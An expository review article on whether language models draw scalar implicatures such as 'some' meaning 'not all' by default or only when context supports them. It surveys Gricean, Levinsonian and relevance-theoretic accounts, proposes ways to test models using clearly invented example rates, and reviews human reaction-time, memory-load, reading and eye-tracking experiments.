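# Do language models compute implicatures by default or only when context licenses them?

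## Scalar implicature and the basic terms

A scalar implicature is an inference from a weaker word to the denial of a stronger one. For example, a colleague asks "Did the tests pass?", and the programmer who ran them answers "Some of them did." Most listeners conclude that at least one test failed. The programmer did not say so, and her answer would still be true if every test had passed. The step from "some" to "not all" is the textbook example, and experimental psychologists have long used it to study how people get from what a speaker says to what she means.

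Suppose a user tells an AI assistant, in place of the colleague, that some of the tests passed. If the assistant concludes that others failed, it opens the log and looks for the failures. If it thinks all of them may have passed, it may move on to the next job. Neither policy is always right. If the user has seen only the first twenty of two hundred results, "some of them passed" is all she can honestly report, and an assistant that starts repairing failures is acting on something nobody has told it. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, worry about the opposite mistake, where an assistant takes "some of the tests failed" to allow that all of them did. Such an assistant gives answers that are literally correct but miss what the user meant. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, make the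 general point that people in conversation constantly add and revise unstated beliefs, and a model has to keep up with them to be useful.

### From "some" to "not all"

John Stuart Mill described this reasoning in 1865, before it was called scalar implicature. In a passage quoted in Geurts's *Quantity Implicatures*, he considers the remark "I saw some of your children to-day". Mill writes that the hearer may infer that the speaker did not see them all, because a speaker who had seen them all would most likely have said so. He adds that the speaker must have known whether the children he saw were all of them.

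A century later the philosopher H. Paul Grice built a general theory around this kind of inference. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) observes that talk is normally a joint effort, in which each party expects the other to contribute what the exchange requires at that point. He calls this expectation the cooperative principle and groups several maxims under it. The most relevant to "some" are Quantity, by which speakers should give as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires, and Quality, by which they should not say what they believe is false or lack adequate evidence for. An implicature is something a speaker conveys that is not part of the literal meaning of her words. The hearer infers it by working out what the speaker must think if she is still cooperating.

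*The Cost of the Epistemic Step* (Spychalska, Reimer and colleagues, 2021) spells out the derivation for "some", and the same derivation applies to the programmer's answer.

The implicature of "Some of them did" depends on a sentence the speaker could have used instead, "All of them did". That sentence is as short, answers the same question and is stronger, because if all the tests passed then some did, but not the other way round. "All" is therefore an alternative to "some", and a word with a stronger alternative of this kind is a scalar word. Following Laurence Horn, linguists arrange these words on scales of strength. *Some Alternatives?* (Barbet and Thierry, 2016) lists several examples, including "always" above "sometimes", "and" above "or" and "finish" above "start".

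This step has two restrictions. First, the alternative has to be about as simple as the original. Without this restriction, a listener who heard "some of them did" would deny both "all of them did" and "some but not all of them did", since both are stronger, and the two denials together contradict the original sentence. Second, the alternative has to make the whole sentence stronger. In "If some of the students fail the test, their teacher will be disappointed", which Barbet and Thierry cite, replacing "some" with "all" makes the claim weaker, so the speaker's choice of "some" gives no reason to infer "not all".

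Next the listener assumes that the programmer is cooperative. Someone who asks whether the tests passed presumably wants to know whether they all did. A speaker who believed that they had would, by the maxim of Quantity, have said "all". She did not, so she does not believe it. Write $p$ for "all the tests passed" and $B(p)$ for "the speaker believes that $p$"; the listener now has

$$\neg B(p).$$

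This conclusion is weaker than it seems. It holds if the programmer knows that a test failed, but also if she doesn't know how the rest of the run went, in which case she couldn't say "all" without violating the maxim of Quality. Grice gives an example of the same conflict between giving enough information and saying only what one has evidence for. Two people are planning a holiday in France, and one would like to visit a friend on the way. He asks where the friend lives, and the other says "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is too vague to be useful, so the hearer concludes that the speaker does not know the town.

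To draw a stronger conclusion, the listener needs Mill's condition, the assumption that the speaker knows whether all the tests passed or at least has an opinion. This means she either believes that all of them passed or believes that not all of them did.

$$B(p) \lor B(\neg p)$$

The previous step ruled out the left-hand side, which leaves $B(\neg p)$, meaning that the programmer believes that not all the tests passed. Linguists call this move from "does not believe that all" to "believes that not all" the epistemic step. Barbet and Thierry illustrate it with a pair of sentences from Bergen and Grodner. One speaker has skimmed an investment report at a client's request and says that some of the real estate investments lost money. Another has meticulously compiled the report and says the same. Only the second speaker can be expected to know about all the investments, so only her statement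 should lead a hearer to infer that some of them did not lose money.

If the listener also trusts the programmer to be right about her own test run, the listener can conclude that not all the tests passed. Grice's general pattern further requires that the speaker knows the hearer can work this out and has done nothing to stop it. Because of this requirement, "not all" counts as something the programmer conveyed rather than just a good guess by the listener.

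Some linguists doubt that "not all" comes from reasoning about the speaker. On the grammatical view, which Spychalska and colleagues present alongside Grice's, a sentence with "some" can contain a silent operator that means roughly "only", so one of its grammatical structures amounts to "only some of them did". That structure is available even when the speaker is poorly informed. Marty and Chemla (2013), in *Scalar implicatures*, point out that the two views still have much in common. Both require a set of alternatives, exclude the stronger one, and treat the decision to exclude it as pragmatic.

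### Two readings, and what moves a listener between them

The programmer's sentence thus has a literal reading, "some and possibly all", and an enriched reading, "some but not all", which includes the implicature. In Marty and Chemla's example, a speaker who says "Some politicians are corrupt" can add "In fact, all of them are" without contradicting herself, so "not all" is not part of the literal meaning. She would contradict herself if she added "In fact, none of them are", because the sentence entails that some politicians are corrupt, which means that this has to hold for the sentence to be true.

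Cancellation is the withdrawal of an implicature. Grice distinguishes explicit cancellation, by an added clause, from contextual cancellation, where the situation makes clear that the usual inference doesn't apply. In conversation, the added clause is often less blunt than "in fact, all of them". Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues took the sentence "Some places nail them for tax" from recorded telephone conversations and wrote the continuation "I think they all do that now." They also count as cancellation remarks that only weaken an implicature. For example, Bo asks whether there is anything to help with, and Aya answers that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks, which suggests that Bo could do it. If Aya adds that they must have gotten around to it by now, the suggestion is weaker but still present.

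A speaker can cancel an implicature by denying it without contradicting what they said. The word "cancel" can be confusing because the listener may have drawn the inference and then given it up, or may never have drawn it. It takes an experiment to tell which happened.

Grice also distinguished implicatures by how much they depend on context. A form of words usually carries a generalized implicature unless something blocks it. In Grice's example, "X is meeting a woman this evening" normally suggests that the woman is not X's wife, mother or sister. A particularized implicature arises only in a specific context. In an example from Kou and colleagues, "I wore gloves" means "no" when it answers "Did you leave fingerprints?" but not otherwise. One utterance can carry both kinds. Barbet and Thierry borrow an exchange from the linguist Robyn Carston in which Anna asks whether the children's summer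 camp went well and Bob replies "Some of them got stomach flu." Anna can infer that not all the children fell ill, and also that the camp went worse than hoped. If she had asked whether all the children were able to sit their exams, Bob's answer would imply nothing about the camp, but she could still infer that not all of them fell ill. The label "generalized" describes this persistence across contexts but does not explain it, and some theorists deny that generalized implicatures are a separate kind.

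Anna's question in that example sets what linguists call the question under discussion, the question that the participants are committed to answering at a given moment. *Information structure in discourse* (Roberts 2012) models conversation as a game of inquiry in which participants make this commitment when they accept a question. In this model, an assertion is relevant if it helps to choose among the possible answers. The question under discussion need not be spoken. Hearers often reconstruct it from the situation or, in English, from which word the speaker stresses.

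The question being answered affects whether a listener infers "not all" from "some". Suppose the software that runs the tests has been broken all morning and a colleague asks "Is it working again?" The reply "Some of the tests passed" answers the question whether or not all of them passed. Saying "all" would have added nothing the question called for, so the argument from Quantity gives little reason to infer "not all".

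Since both readings are legitimate, an experimenter usually cannot mark a single answer as a mistake. She can instead measure the enrichment rate, which is the share of answers that take the enriched reading. Kou and colleagues put each sentence to a model several times, exclude answers that choose neither reading, calculate the enriched share of the rest, and average these shares over all the sentences. If one sentence gets the enriched reading in nine answers out of ten and another in three out of ten, the rate is 60%. The rate varies a great deal from one scalar word to the next, a pattern known as scalar diversity.

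Over-interpretation means drawing an implicature more often than people do for the same sentence in the same context, or drawing one that the context does not support. A high rate is therefore not a fault in itself. If people give the enriched reading in 60 of 100 answers and a model gives it in 95, the model over-interprets, even if each of the 95 answers is defensible on its own. A model also over-interprets if it infers "not all" when the speaker only skimmed the investment report, and one such answer can be enough to show the error.

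### What a reader needs to know about language models

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, usually a word or part of one. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the procedure. Developers first train it to predict the next token in very large collections of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a text plausibly, and post-training then turns it into an assistant. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a common sequence of stages for a family of models whose data and code they published. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now consists of prompts paired with good responses. In preference tuning, developers supply a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt and adjust the model to make the chosen one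 more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In the variant that *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes, a rule-based checker scores the answers, which suits mathematics and code. A reasoning model also learns to write a thinking trace, a text it produces before the final answer. Any of these stages might change how a model interprets the word "some". Ettinger and colleagues released the intermediate versions of their models as well as the finished ones, so an experimenter can look for the stage at which any change occurs.

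### The question

Psycholinguists have long disagreed about how people get from "some" to "not all", and both of the main accounts can be applied to language models. On the default account, a model would infer "not all" from "some" automatically and withdraw the inference only when there is evidence against it. On the context-driven account, it would draw the inference only when the context, including the question under discussion and what the speaker can know, supports it.

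## What the default and context-driven accounts predict about a language model

### Levinson's default account

The default account that psycholinguists usually test comes from the linguist Stephen Levinson's book *Presumptive Meanings* (2000). It starts from the fact that speech is slow. Levinson (2024), in *The Dark Matter of Pragmatics*, puts the physical maximum at seven or eight syllables a second, which for English is at most 96 bits of information per second. Measured rates across many languages are closer to 39. Understanding is much faster, since listeners can easily follow a recording of fast speech played at three times its speed. Speakers can therefore save time by leaving part of the message for the listener to infer, and they save the most time when both can rely on the same inferences every time.

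Levinson proposes three heuristics that speaker and hearer both take for granted. Green, in a review of *Presumptive Meanings*, illustrates them with Levinson's toy world of coloured blocks. The Q heuristic is that what isn't said isn't so, so "There's a blue pyramid on the red cube" implies that there is no cone on the cube. The I heuristic is that a simple description fits the typical case, so the hearer infers from the same sentence that the pyramid rests directly on the cube. The M heuristic is that an unusual description signals an unusual case, so "The blue cuboid block is supported by the red cube" suggests that the block is not quite a cube, or is not sitting squarely. Where these inferences conflict, Q takes priority over M, and M over I.

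The inference from "some" to "not all" comes from the Q heuristic, which needs a contrast that listeners have ready. *Processing Scalar Implicature* (Degen and Tanenhaus, 2014) explains that "some" and "all" suit the default account because they form a very short list, which a listener could store and consult automatically in any context. Inferences that depend on a particular situation have no such list and should be slower.

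Levinson accepts that context can block the inference from "some" to "not all". Bultinck, in another review of *Presumptive Meanings*, describes the procedure, which Levinson calls "Gazdar's bucket". The bucket is the hearer's picture of the conversation. Whatever the sentence entails goes in first, and then each implicature goes in only if it is compatible with what the bucket already holds. If the hearer knows that every test passed, "not all" stays out. Levinson's distinctive claim is that hearers draw the inference without effort and need effort only to cancel it.

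Versions of the default account differ on whether context cancels an implicature that is merely irrelevant. Suppose a colleague asks whether any of the tests passed, and the programmer answers "Some of them did." The implicature "not all" is irrelevant to the question but contradicts nothing, so under the bucket procedure it should stay. Degen and Tanenhaus, however, treat this kind of question as cancelling the implicature. Levinson writes only that a context which such inferences "do not fit" can cancel them, which is compatible with both views. Anyone testing a model therefore has to decide beforehand which version of the default account to test.

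### The relevance-theoretic account

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson published relevance theory in 1986, and Robyn Carston and others applied it to scalar words. The theory has no special rule for "some". According to Allott's *Conversational implicature* (2018), Levinson reduced Grice's maxims to three principles, while Sperber and Wilson replaced them with a single principle of relevance. In this theory, an utterance is more relevant when the hearer can draw more useful conclusions from it, or draw them with less effort. Hearers try out interpretations in order of ease and stop at the first that is relevant enough.

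When "Some of the tests passed" answers the earlier question about the broken test software, the literal reading is enough, so the colleague never computes an implicature that would need to be cancelled. If she wants to know whether the release can go out, which requires every test to pass, the literal reading, "some and possibly all", doesn't answer her question. Adding "not all" does, so the inference is worth the effort.

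Degen and Tanenhaus point out that relevance theory allows some implicatures to be fast. Where the context strongly supports "not all", the hearer may reach it without extra processing effort. Degen and Tanenhaus distinguish this view from the stricter Literal-First hypothesis of the psychologists Yi Ting Huang and Jesse Snedeker, on which people always compute the literal reading before the enriched one.

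Marty and Chemla describe default and non-default models with the same three stages: the hearer composes the literal meaning, enriches it, and can then cancel the enrichment. The models differ in whether she can access the literal meaning at the first stage. On the default model she cannot, and can reach "some and possibly all" only by first deriving "some but not all".

Levinson objects that relevance theory leaves no room for a level between literal meaning and one-off inferences, although some inferences plainly recur across conversations. He also doubts that anyone can explain how a hearer finds the intended inference among countless possible ones within a few hundred milliseconds, though he concedes that this is an open problem for the whole field. Bultinck argues against Levinson that an implicature which turns up every time is hard to tell from plain word meaning. His example is "three",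 which means exactly three in ordinary use, so he sees no point in giving it the meaning "at least three" and then an implicature that always removes the "at least". The argument is weaker for "some", which people do use when all is possible, but a version of it, discussed below, applies to models.

### Two views that blur the choice

Degen and Tanenhaus, in *Making Inferences*, call the question of whether implicatures arise by default "overly simplistic". On their constraint-based view, a listener weighs many cues together, including the question under discussion, what the speaker knows, what usually happens in the world, which other words the speaker could have used, and the exact form of the sentence. The total support from these cues determines both how probable an implicature is and how quickly it arises. In one of their experiments, a machine released all 13 of its gumballs. People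 agreed with "You got some gumballs" 91% of the time, but with "You got some of the gumballs" only 58% of the time, because "of the" made the "not all" reading more likely. The view is context-driven, but it allows the implicature from "some" to behave like a default wherever the cues all favor it. It predicts that a language model will interpret "some" as "some but not all" at intermediate rates in contexts with intermediate support, so testing a series of contexts is more informative than testing only two.

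The grammatical view also blurs the choice between default and context-driven accounts. Chierchia (2017), in *Scalar Implicatures and Their Interface with Grammar*, derives "not all" from the silent "only" of the previous section. He supports this with the linguist Danny Fox's thought experiment about a game-show host who knows where the money is but gives contestants only hints. Nobody expects the host to tell all she knows, so Grice's maxim of Quantity cannot apply, yet contestants still draw scalar implicatures from her hints. Van Tiel, in *Approaches to scalar inferences*, lists three answers linguists have given about when the silent "only" is present: it is always present but does nothing when the stronger alternative is irrelevant; it is present unless it would weaken the sentence; or it is present only where it strengthens the sentence. On the first answer, the silent "only" is there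 by default, but its effect depends on context. Van Tiel, who favours Grice's approach, objects that all three answers are stipulations. A more basic difficulty for anyone who has only a model's answers is that an enrichment rate looks the same whether the model reasons about the speaker or picks one of two grammatical structures.

### Four things "by default" could mean for a model

Levinson's reason for expecting defaults, that they save speakers articulation, does not apply to a language model, which has no vocal tract. A model could still have learned to enrich by default from text written by people who do. It also has no reaction time to measure in the usual sense, because a standard model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token. The claims about behaviour do carry over, and "the model enriches by default" could mean any of four of them.

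"By default" could mean that the model enriches a sentence even without context. Given only "Some students passed", it would conclude that some failed. This claim is the easiest to test but the least informative, because the model can still assume a context when none is given. Degen and Tanenhaus, in *Constraint-based pragmatic processing*, warn that participants supply a value for any factor the experimenter leaves open. A model may likewise treat the sentence as coming from a teacher who has seen all the results, in which case the context-driven account also predicts enrichment.

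"By default" could also mean that the model enriches at the same rate in every context. A model might infer "not all" from the bare sentence but drop the inference after "Did any students pass?", so it enriches without context but its rate varies. A model that gives the enriched reading in 20% of answers in every context has a constant rate, even though it mostly reads "some" literally. Levinson doesn't predict a constant rate, since his defaults give way when the context contradicts them.

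A third possibility is that the model enriches first and withdraws the enrichment later. This is closest to Levinson's own claim, and testing it requires evidence about the steps before the final answer. Kou and colleagues cut a model's thinking trace at successive points and forced an answer at each. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave the enriched reading of "some" in only 38.8% of its answers. With thinking on, 67.4% of its traces yielded an enriched answer at some early cut and a literal one at the end. This count is lenient, because one enriched answer at any of up to eight cuts was enough, and a forced answer is only indirect evidence of what the model was computing. Still, the model often enriched and then withdrew, even though enrichment was not its usual answer with thinking off. Kou and colleagues use "default" for the reading a model gives without thinking, and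 they decline to tie the term to a cognitive mechanism.

Finally, a model could store "not all" with the word "some", so that its internal representation of "some" includes "not all" before the surrounding text has any influence. Such a model could still answer literally if later stages of the computation discard "not all". Another model might not store "not all" with the word, but infer it every time from the sentence as a whole. An experimenter could not distinguish these models by their enrichment rates and would have to look inside them. Bultinck's complaint about "three" applies here. If the stored "not all" can never be removed, the model has learned that "some" means "some but not all", and it should treat "Some students passed; in fact, all of them did" as a contradiction.

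An early experiment on models shows how easy it is to confuse these meanings. Cho and Kim (2024), in *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs*, tested BERT and GPT-2, two small models that were already old at the time, on 198 sentences such as "Some information should be secret." First they compared each model's internal representation of each sentence with its representations of versions such as "Not all information should be secret" and "Possibly all information should be secret". The "not all" version was closer for 170 sentences in BERT and 145 in GPT-2. Then they put a question with "all" or "any" before each sentence and measured surprisal, which is higher when the model gives a continuation a lower probability. The question made no significant difference for BERT. GPT-2's median surprisal was 6.33 after "all" and 6.09 after "any". Cho and Kim concluded that BERT fits the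 default model and GPT-2 the context-driven one.

The experiment cannot support that conclusion, because neither of its tests established which reading a model takes in which context. The comparison of representations is relevant to enrichment without context, and perhaps to storage, but the statistical model estimated an average effect in GPT-2 of less than 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The representation of "Possibly all information" might also differ just because the phrase is an odd way to begin a sentence. The surprisal test measures how well an answer follows a question, and a model can assign "some" a higher probability as a reply to "any" than to "all" without interpreting it differently. BERT's surprisal was close to zero after both questions, which left almost no room for a measurable effect of context.

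### Two explanations that are neither account

A model may read "some" literally, as "at least one", even when the question and the speaker's knowledge both favour "not all". Logic textbooks and mathematical writing use the word this way, and post-training that rewards strict deduction could spread that use to ordinary conversation. Such a model would rarely infer "not all" in a context that doesn't support the inference, which can look like sensitivity to context unless researchers also test the model in a context that does.

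Alternatively, the model may infer "not all" from background knowledge, whatever the speaker said. Exams that every student passes are uncommon, so a model that has learned this could answer that some students failed after "Some students passed", and give the same answer after "The results came out on Monday." It would appear to enrich by default even though the word "some" had no effect on its answer. Researchers can check for this by removing the scalar sentence and asking again, a control that a later section covers.

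The table compares these two explanations with the two accounts. "Enriched" and "literal" refer to the reading reflected in the model's answer. The entry for a model with a prior belief is "not all" because the model's answer doesn't depend on the word "some".

| Test | Default account | Context-driven account | Literal habit | Prior belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Some students passed", no context | Enriched | Depends on the context the model assumes | Literal | "Not all" |
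| Same sentence after "Did all the students pass?" | Enriched | Enriched | Literal | "Not all" |
| After "Did any students pass?" | Enriched, unless irrelevance is enough to cancel | Literal | Literal | "Not all" |
| Speaker has seen only half the results | Literal in the end | Literal | Literal | "Not all" |
| Same speaker, answer forced early | Enriched | Literal | Literal | "Not all" |
| Speaker adds "In fact, all of them did" | Literal in the end | Literal | Literal | "All", if the model trusts the speaker over its belief |
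| More thinking before the answer | Less enrichment where something counts against it | More enrichment where it repays the effort | Still literal | No clear change |
| No scalar sentence at all | No inference | No inference | No inference | "Not all" |

In the row for the speaker who has seen half the results, both accounts predict that the model ends with the literal reading. Only an earlier answer could distinguish the accounts, and that assumes the model has processed what the speaker knows by then.

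The row on thinking also rests on an assumption, because Kou and colleagues derive its opposing predictions by treating thinking tokens as a stand-in for mental effort. If enrichment takes effort, more tokens should produce more enrichment. If enrichment is a default and the model uses its tokens to check what strictly follows from the sentence, more tokens should produce less enrichment, while indirect answers, which a model can reach only by inference, should hold steady or improve. A context-driven model might also use extra thinking to notice that the speaker has seen only half the results, and enrichment would then fall for a reason unrelated to defaults.

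### Three invented models

Suppose an experimenter collects 100 answers from each of three models in each of two contexts. In the supporting context, someone asks whether all the students passed, and the speaker has the complete results. In the non-supporting context, someone asks whether any passed, and everything else stays the same. The models and their rates are invented.

| Invented model | Supporting context | Non-supporting context |
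|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 88% |
| B | 70% | 30% |
| C | 5% | 4% |

Changing the question hardly changes how often model A enriches "some" to "not all". With 100 independent answers per context, the 95% confidence interval for its two-point gap runs from about −7 to +11 points, so the gap could easily be chance. If people enrich much less often in the non-supporting context, model A over-interprets there. It is less clear that these rates support the default account. A default inference that persists even when "not all" is irrelevant would produce them, but so would a stored meaning, a prior belief that some students always fail, or insensitivity to the question. An easy next test is to add "In fact, all of them did." If the model then answers that everyone passed, it can at least cancel "not all" when something contradicts it, as Levinson requires. If it answers that the speaker has contradicted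 herself, "not all" is probably part of the meaning it assigns to "some".

Model B's gap is 40 points, with an interval of roughly 27 to 53. Context clearly affects its answers, which rules out a constant rate and makes a prior belief unlikely to be the whole explanation. These numbers fit a context-driven model, but they also fit one that enriches 70 times in 100 in both contexts and, in the non-supporting one, withdraws 40 of those 70 inferences before it answers. The averages also don't show whether context affects every sentence equally. The rate of enriched readings might drop from 70% to 30% for each sentence, as we would expect on the constraint-based view if the sentences are alike. Or 30 sentences in 100 might always receive the enriched reading, 30 never, and the other 40 only in the supporting context. Asking about each sentence several times would distinguish these two patterns.

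Model C has nearly the same gap as model A, but it would be a mistake to group them together as models that don't respond to context. Model C's rate is so low in the supporting context that a non-supporting context can barely lower it. That 5% rate is more informative than the gap, because both accounts predict enrichment when someone asks about all the students and a well-informed speaker answers "some", and model C rarely enriches there. The obvious explanation is that it habitually reads "some" literally, but the rates do not show whether it never draws the inference or draws it and then rejects it. The way the experimenter asked could also be responsible. *Linking Hypothesis and Number of Response Options Modulate Inferred Scalar Implicature Rate*, a study on people, reports that two of the experimenter's choices change the measured rate. If the experimenter asked model C whether "Some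 students passed" is true when all of them did, "yes" is a reasonable answer, because the sentence is literally true. She should ask what the speaker meant before concluding that the model cannot infer "not all".

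## How experiments on people separated the two accounts

An enrichment rate shows which reading people settle on, but not how they got there. Psycholinguists tried to find out how by measuring time and effort. *Some utterances are underinformative* (Bott and Noveck, 2004) sets out what each account predicts. On the default account, the literal reading should take at least as long as the enriched one, because people must first cancel the enrichment. On relevance theory, the enriched reading should take longer. Bott and Noveck concede that Levinson never made the first prediction himself. They derived it from the general idea of a default, and most later experiments test this derived model.

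The speed of an inference is only indirect evidence of whether it is a default. Grodner, Klein and colleagues (2010), in *"Some," and possibly all, scalar inferences are not delayed*, distinguish the question of when an inference arises from the question of whether it depends on context. A default inference might take a while to affect behaviour, and one that depends on context might be almost immediate. A delay is therefore evidence against the simplest default model, but finding no delay does not support that model.

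### Judging sentences true or false

Bott and Noveck used sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals", which is true on the literal reading and false on the enriched one, so a participant's answer shows which reading they used. In the first of four experiments, French speakers judged the sentences in two sessions. They were told to take "some" as "some and possibly all" in one session and as "some but not all" in the other, and they were slower and less accurate with the second instruction. People may be slower to reject a sentence than to accept it, so the second experiment made the same key correct under both instructions, and the delay remained. The third experiment gave no instructions about "some". Participants chose the enriched reading 59% of the time, and those answers took longest. In the fourth, participants had to respond within either 900 milliseconds or three seconds, and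 they gave more literal answers under the shorter limit. Grodner and colleagues put the delay for enriched answers at more than 600 milliseconds.

They also give the main objection, which is that participants may spend the extra time checking the enriched reading, not deriving it. A participant can accept the literal reading just by thinking of elephants that are mammals, but to reject the enriched reading, she must also look for an elephant that is not a mammal and fail to find one.

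A second objection is that when participants choose their own reading, slow answers may come from slow people. In *Online interpretation of scalar quantifiers*, Huang and Snedeker (2009) describe work by Aidan Feeney and colleagues, who noticed that the participants who enriched in one earlier experiment were also slower on the other sentences. Feeney's group ran a similar experiment with fewer trials and more variety. This time, individuals gave a mix of answers, and their enriched answers were no slower than their literal ones. *Some Differences in Some* later sorted people into those who always enrich, those who never do and those who switch. Faster responders were more likely to be consistently literal, which fits Bott and Noveck's result but also Feeney's worry about cautious participants.

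Bott, Bailey and Grodner answered the first objection by adding "Only some elephants are mammals", which requires the same search for a non-mammalian elephant but no implicature. Participants correctly rejected the "only some" sentences faster than the plain "some" sentences, so the search cannot account for the whole delay. But "only" may also make the sentence easier to reject by drawing attention to elephants that are not mammals.

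Tomlinson, Bailey and Bott (2013), in *Possibly all of that and then some*, raised that weakness and tracked mouse movements instead. They displayed each sentence one word at a time and had participants move the cursor from the bottom of the screen to "true" or "false" in the top corners. Someone who merely takes longer to decide should move up the middle and then turn towards the answer, while someone who first judges the sentence true and then reconsiders should start towards "true" before turning towards "false".

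In the first experiment, feedback trained 20 students to give the enriched reading and 20 to give the literal one. Enriched answers took 1,295 milliseconds on average and literal answers 856. For enriched answers, the average mouse path strayed about a quarter of the way from the middle of the screen towards the "true" side before turning to "false". For literal answers, it went directly to "true". A second experiment, with 32 students and no training on the critical sentences, produced the same two paths. The third, with 24 students, added "No elephants are mammals". The mouse did not drift towards "true" for this sentence, as it should have if the earlier drift had occurred only because elephants are mammals.

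This is stronger evidence against the default account than a delay alone. If people computed "not all" first, those who ended at "true" should have started by moving the mouse towards "false". But one control sentence makes the paths harder to interpret. People also moved towards "false" first on "No elephants are insects", which is true, and Tomlinson and colleagues offer only a post hoc explanation, that people had trouble combining "no" with a false idea. They also accept that a constraint-based listener could produce the curved path if the information favouring the enriched reading arrived late.

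All these experiments use sentences that people wouldn't say in conversation. "Some elephants are mammals" has no particular speaker and doesn't answer a question, so on the context-driven account, a listener has little reason to enrich it. Such sentences are a reasonable test of an inference that is supposed to arise regardless of context, but they show little about how quickly people enrich a sentence when the context supports it.

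### Adding a memory task

If an inference is automatic, people should still make it when they are busy with something else. *When People Are More Logical Under Cognitive Load* (De Neys and Schaeken, 2007) tested this with 56 psychology students. Each trial began with a pattern of dots in a three-by-three grid, shown for 850 milliseconds. Easy patterns had three dots in a line, and hard ones had four scattered dots. The student kept the pattern in mind, judged a sentence such as "Some tuna are fish", and then reproduced the pattern. On the default account, a hard pattern should interfere with cancelling the inference and so leave more enriched answers. If enrichment itself takes effort, a hard pattern should lead to fewer of them.

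Students gave slightly fewer enriched answers with the hard patterns (7.32 out of ten) than with the easy ones (7.89). Their enriched answers also took about 700 milliseconds longer with the hard patterns, while their literal answers took no longer. They judged obviously true or false sentences correctly more than nine times in ten under both conditions, so they had not started agreeing with everything.

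De Neys and Schaeken reply to the complaint that the effect is small by saying that nobody expects an everyday inference to be very demanding, and that any decrease contradicts the default prediction. This works as an argument against a fully automatic inference. The small effect is less encouraging for anyone repeating the experiment with a model, because rewording the prompt could easily change the rate by half a sentence in ten.

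A heavy memory load might also interfere with checking the enriched reading, as in the objection to Bott and Noveck. Marty and Chemla therefore repeated the experiment with 16 French speakers and added sentences such as "Only some snakes are reptiles". With the hard patterns, the enrichment rate for plain "some" fell from 54% to 34%. The rate of correct rejections for the "only some" sentences stayed between 72% and 79%, with no reliable change. Both kinds of sentence require considering "all" and excluding it. Marty and Chemla conclude that the memory load interferes with deciding whether to enrich, a decision that "only" makes unnecessary.

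Their explanation fits a context-driven account well, since a context that clearly favours one reading should make the decision easier. They propose this as a prediction for later work because their own sentences had no context. Sixteen people is also a small sample for distinguishing two stages of processing. *Some Differences in Some* found that working memory capacity did not predict which of its three groups a person belonged to. This result is compatible with the memory explanation, since a task can use memory even if people with better memories don't do it differently, but it adds no further support.

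It is also uncertain whether the result holds for scalar words in general. Van Tiel, Marty and colleagues (2019) examined this question in *Scalar inferences and cognitive load* with sentences about pictures, using memorized grids in one experiment and time limits in another. *Scales and scalarity* compared seven scalar words, including "low" and "scarce". The implicature of "some" is negative ("not all"), whereas "Water is scarce" has the positive implicature that there is at least a little water. If only words like "some" require extra effort, the effort may come from processing a negation rather than from drawing an implicature. Much of the evidence for this explanation compares words that also differ in other ways.

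Memory load does not push people towards the weaker reading of every word. In an experiment by Marty, Chemla and Benjamin Spector, people preferred to read a number as "at least" when the memory task was easy and as "exactly" when it was hard. A tester who finds that distraction makes a model more literal about "some" should also test "three" before describing this as a general effect on implicature.

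### Reading times in two contexts

*Are generalised scalar implicatures generated by default?* (Breheny, Katsos and Williams, 2006) tested the effect of context directly. Participants pressed a key to read short texts phrase by phrase. In one version, Mary asks John whether he intends to host all his relatives in his tiny apartment. In the other, she finds him cleaning the apartment and asks why. In both, John answers that he intends to host some of his relatives, and readers learn in the next sentence that the rest would stay in a nearby hotel.

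Only Mary's first question makes "not all" relevant. If readers enrich "some" only in that version, they should spend longer on "some of his relatives" there. They should then read "the rest" more easily, because they have already inferred that some relatives are left over. Breheny and colleagues found both effects. They also found that readers spent longer on "or" in contexts that supported "not both". On the default account, readers should have inferred "not all" in both versions and spent any extra time withdrawing it in the second.

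Huang and Snedeker object that the two versions differ in more than relevance. The first contains the word "all", repeats more of the wording that follows and mentions "all his relatives" as a group. Readers may therefore understand "the rest" easily without computing an implicature, because the text has already introduced the group it belongs to. Grodner and colleagues suggest another explanation for the slower reading of "some of his relatives". A reader who takes "some" to mean "some but not all" has to keep track of two groups of relatives instead of one, and setting up the second group could take time even if the inference itself were immediate.

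Later experiments reproduced only part of the pattern. *Some inferences still take time* (Huang and Snedeker, 2018) lists five studies that did not consistently find the longer reading time at "some". One of them, *The Realization of Scalar Inferences* (2013), reports sensitivity to context without extra processing. The advantage at "the rest" depends on how soon the phrase follows "some". In the original experiment, the gap was about two seconds. When Joshua Hartshorne and Snedeker shortened a similar gap from about 2,400 milliseconds to 900, the advantage disappeared. This suggests readers need time before they can use "not all", which is hard to reconcile with an automatic inference. The slowdown at "some" is much weaker evidence, and researchers testing models should not treat it as an established human result to reproduce.

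### Following listeners' eyes

Eye movements give a more continuous record, since people tend to look at what they think a speaker is talking about. In their 2009 experiments, Huang and Snedeker told participants a short story while placing pictures in front of them. By the end, one girl had two of the four socks and another had all three soccer balls. The participants then heard "Point to the girl that has some of the socks." Until the end of "socks", the sentence could have ended in "soccer balls", and the literal reading of "some" fits both girls. Before that point, listeners could identify the girl with the socks only by using the enriched reading, "some but not all".

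In the first experiment, twenty students looked at the two girls during this ambiguous stretch, and the correct girl received 68% of those looks after "two", 66% after "all", 59% after "three" and 48%, about chance, after "some". A reliable preference for her after "some" took about a second to appear, by which time participants could identify her from the noun. In a second experiment, with twenty more students, the preference appeared after about 800 milliseconds. When the other girl had no socks, the literal meaning of "some" was enough to identify the correct girl, and participants found her quickly. The delay occurred even though "not all" was correct on every trial with "some" and nothing ever cancelled it.

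Grodner and colleagues changed the procedure and the delay disappeared. A recording first told their 25 participants how many objects of each kind there were. The instructions then avoided number words and shortened "some of" to "summa", which signals early that "of" is coming. Listeners began to favour the correct person 200 to 300 milliseconds after the start of "summa", as early as they did after "alla" and "nunna". Planning an eye movement takes at least about 200 milliseconds. A statistical comparison favoured equal speed by roughly 21 to 1 over the vaguest hypothesis that "alla" was faster, though it could not rule out a very small difference.

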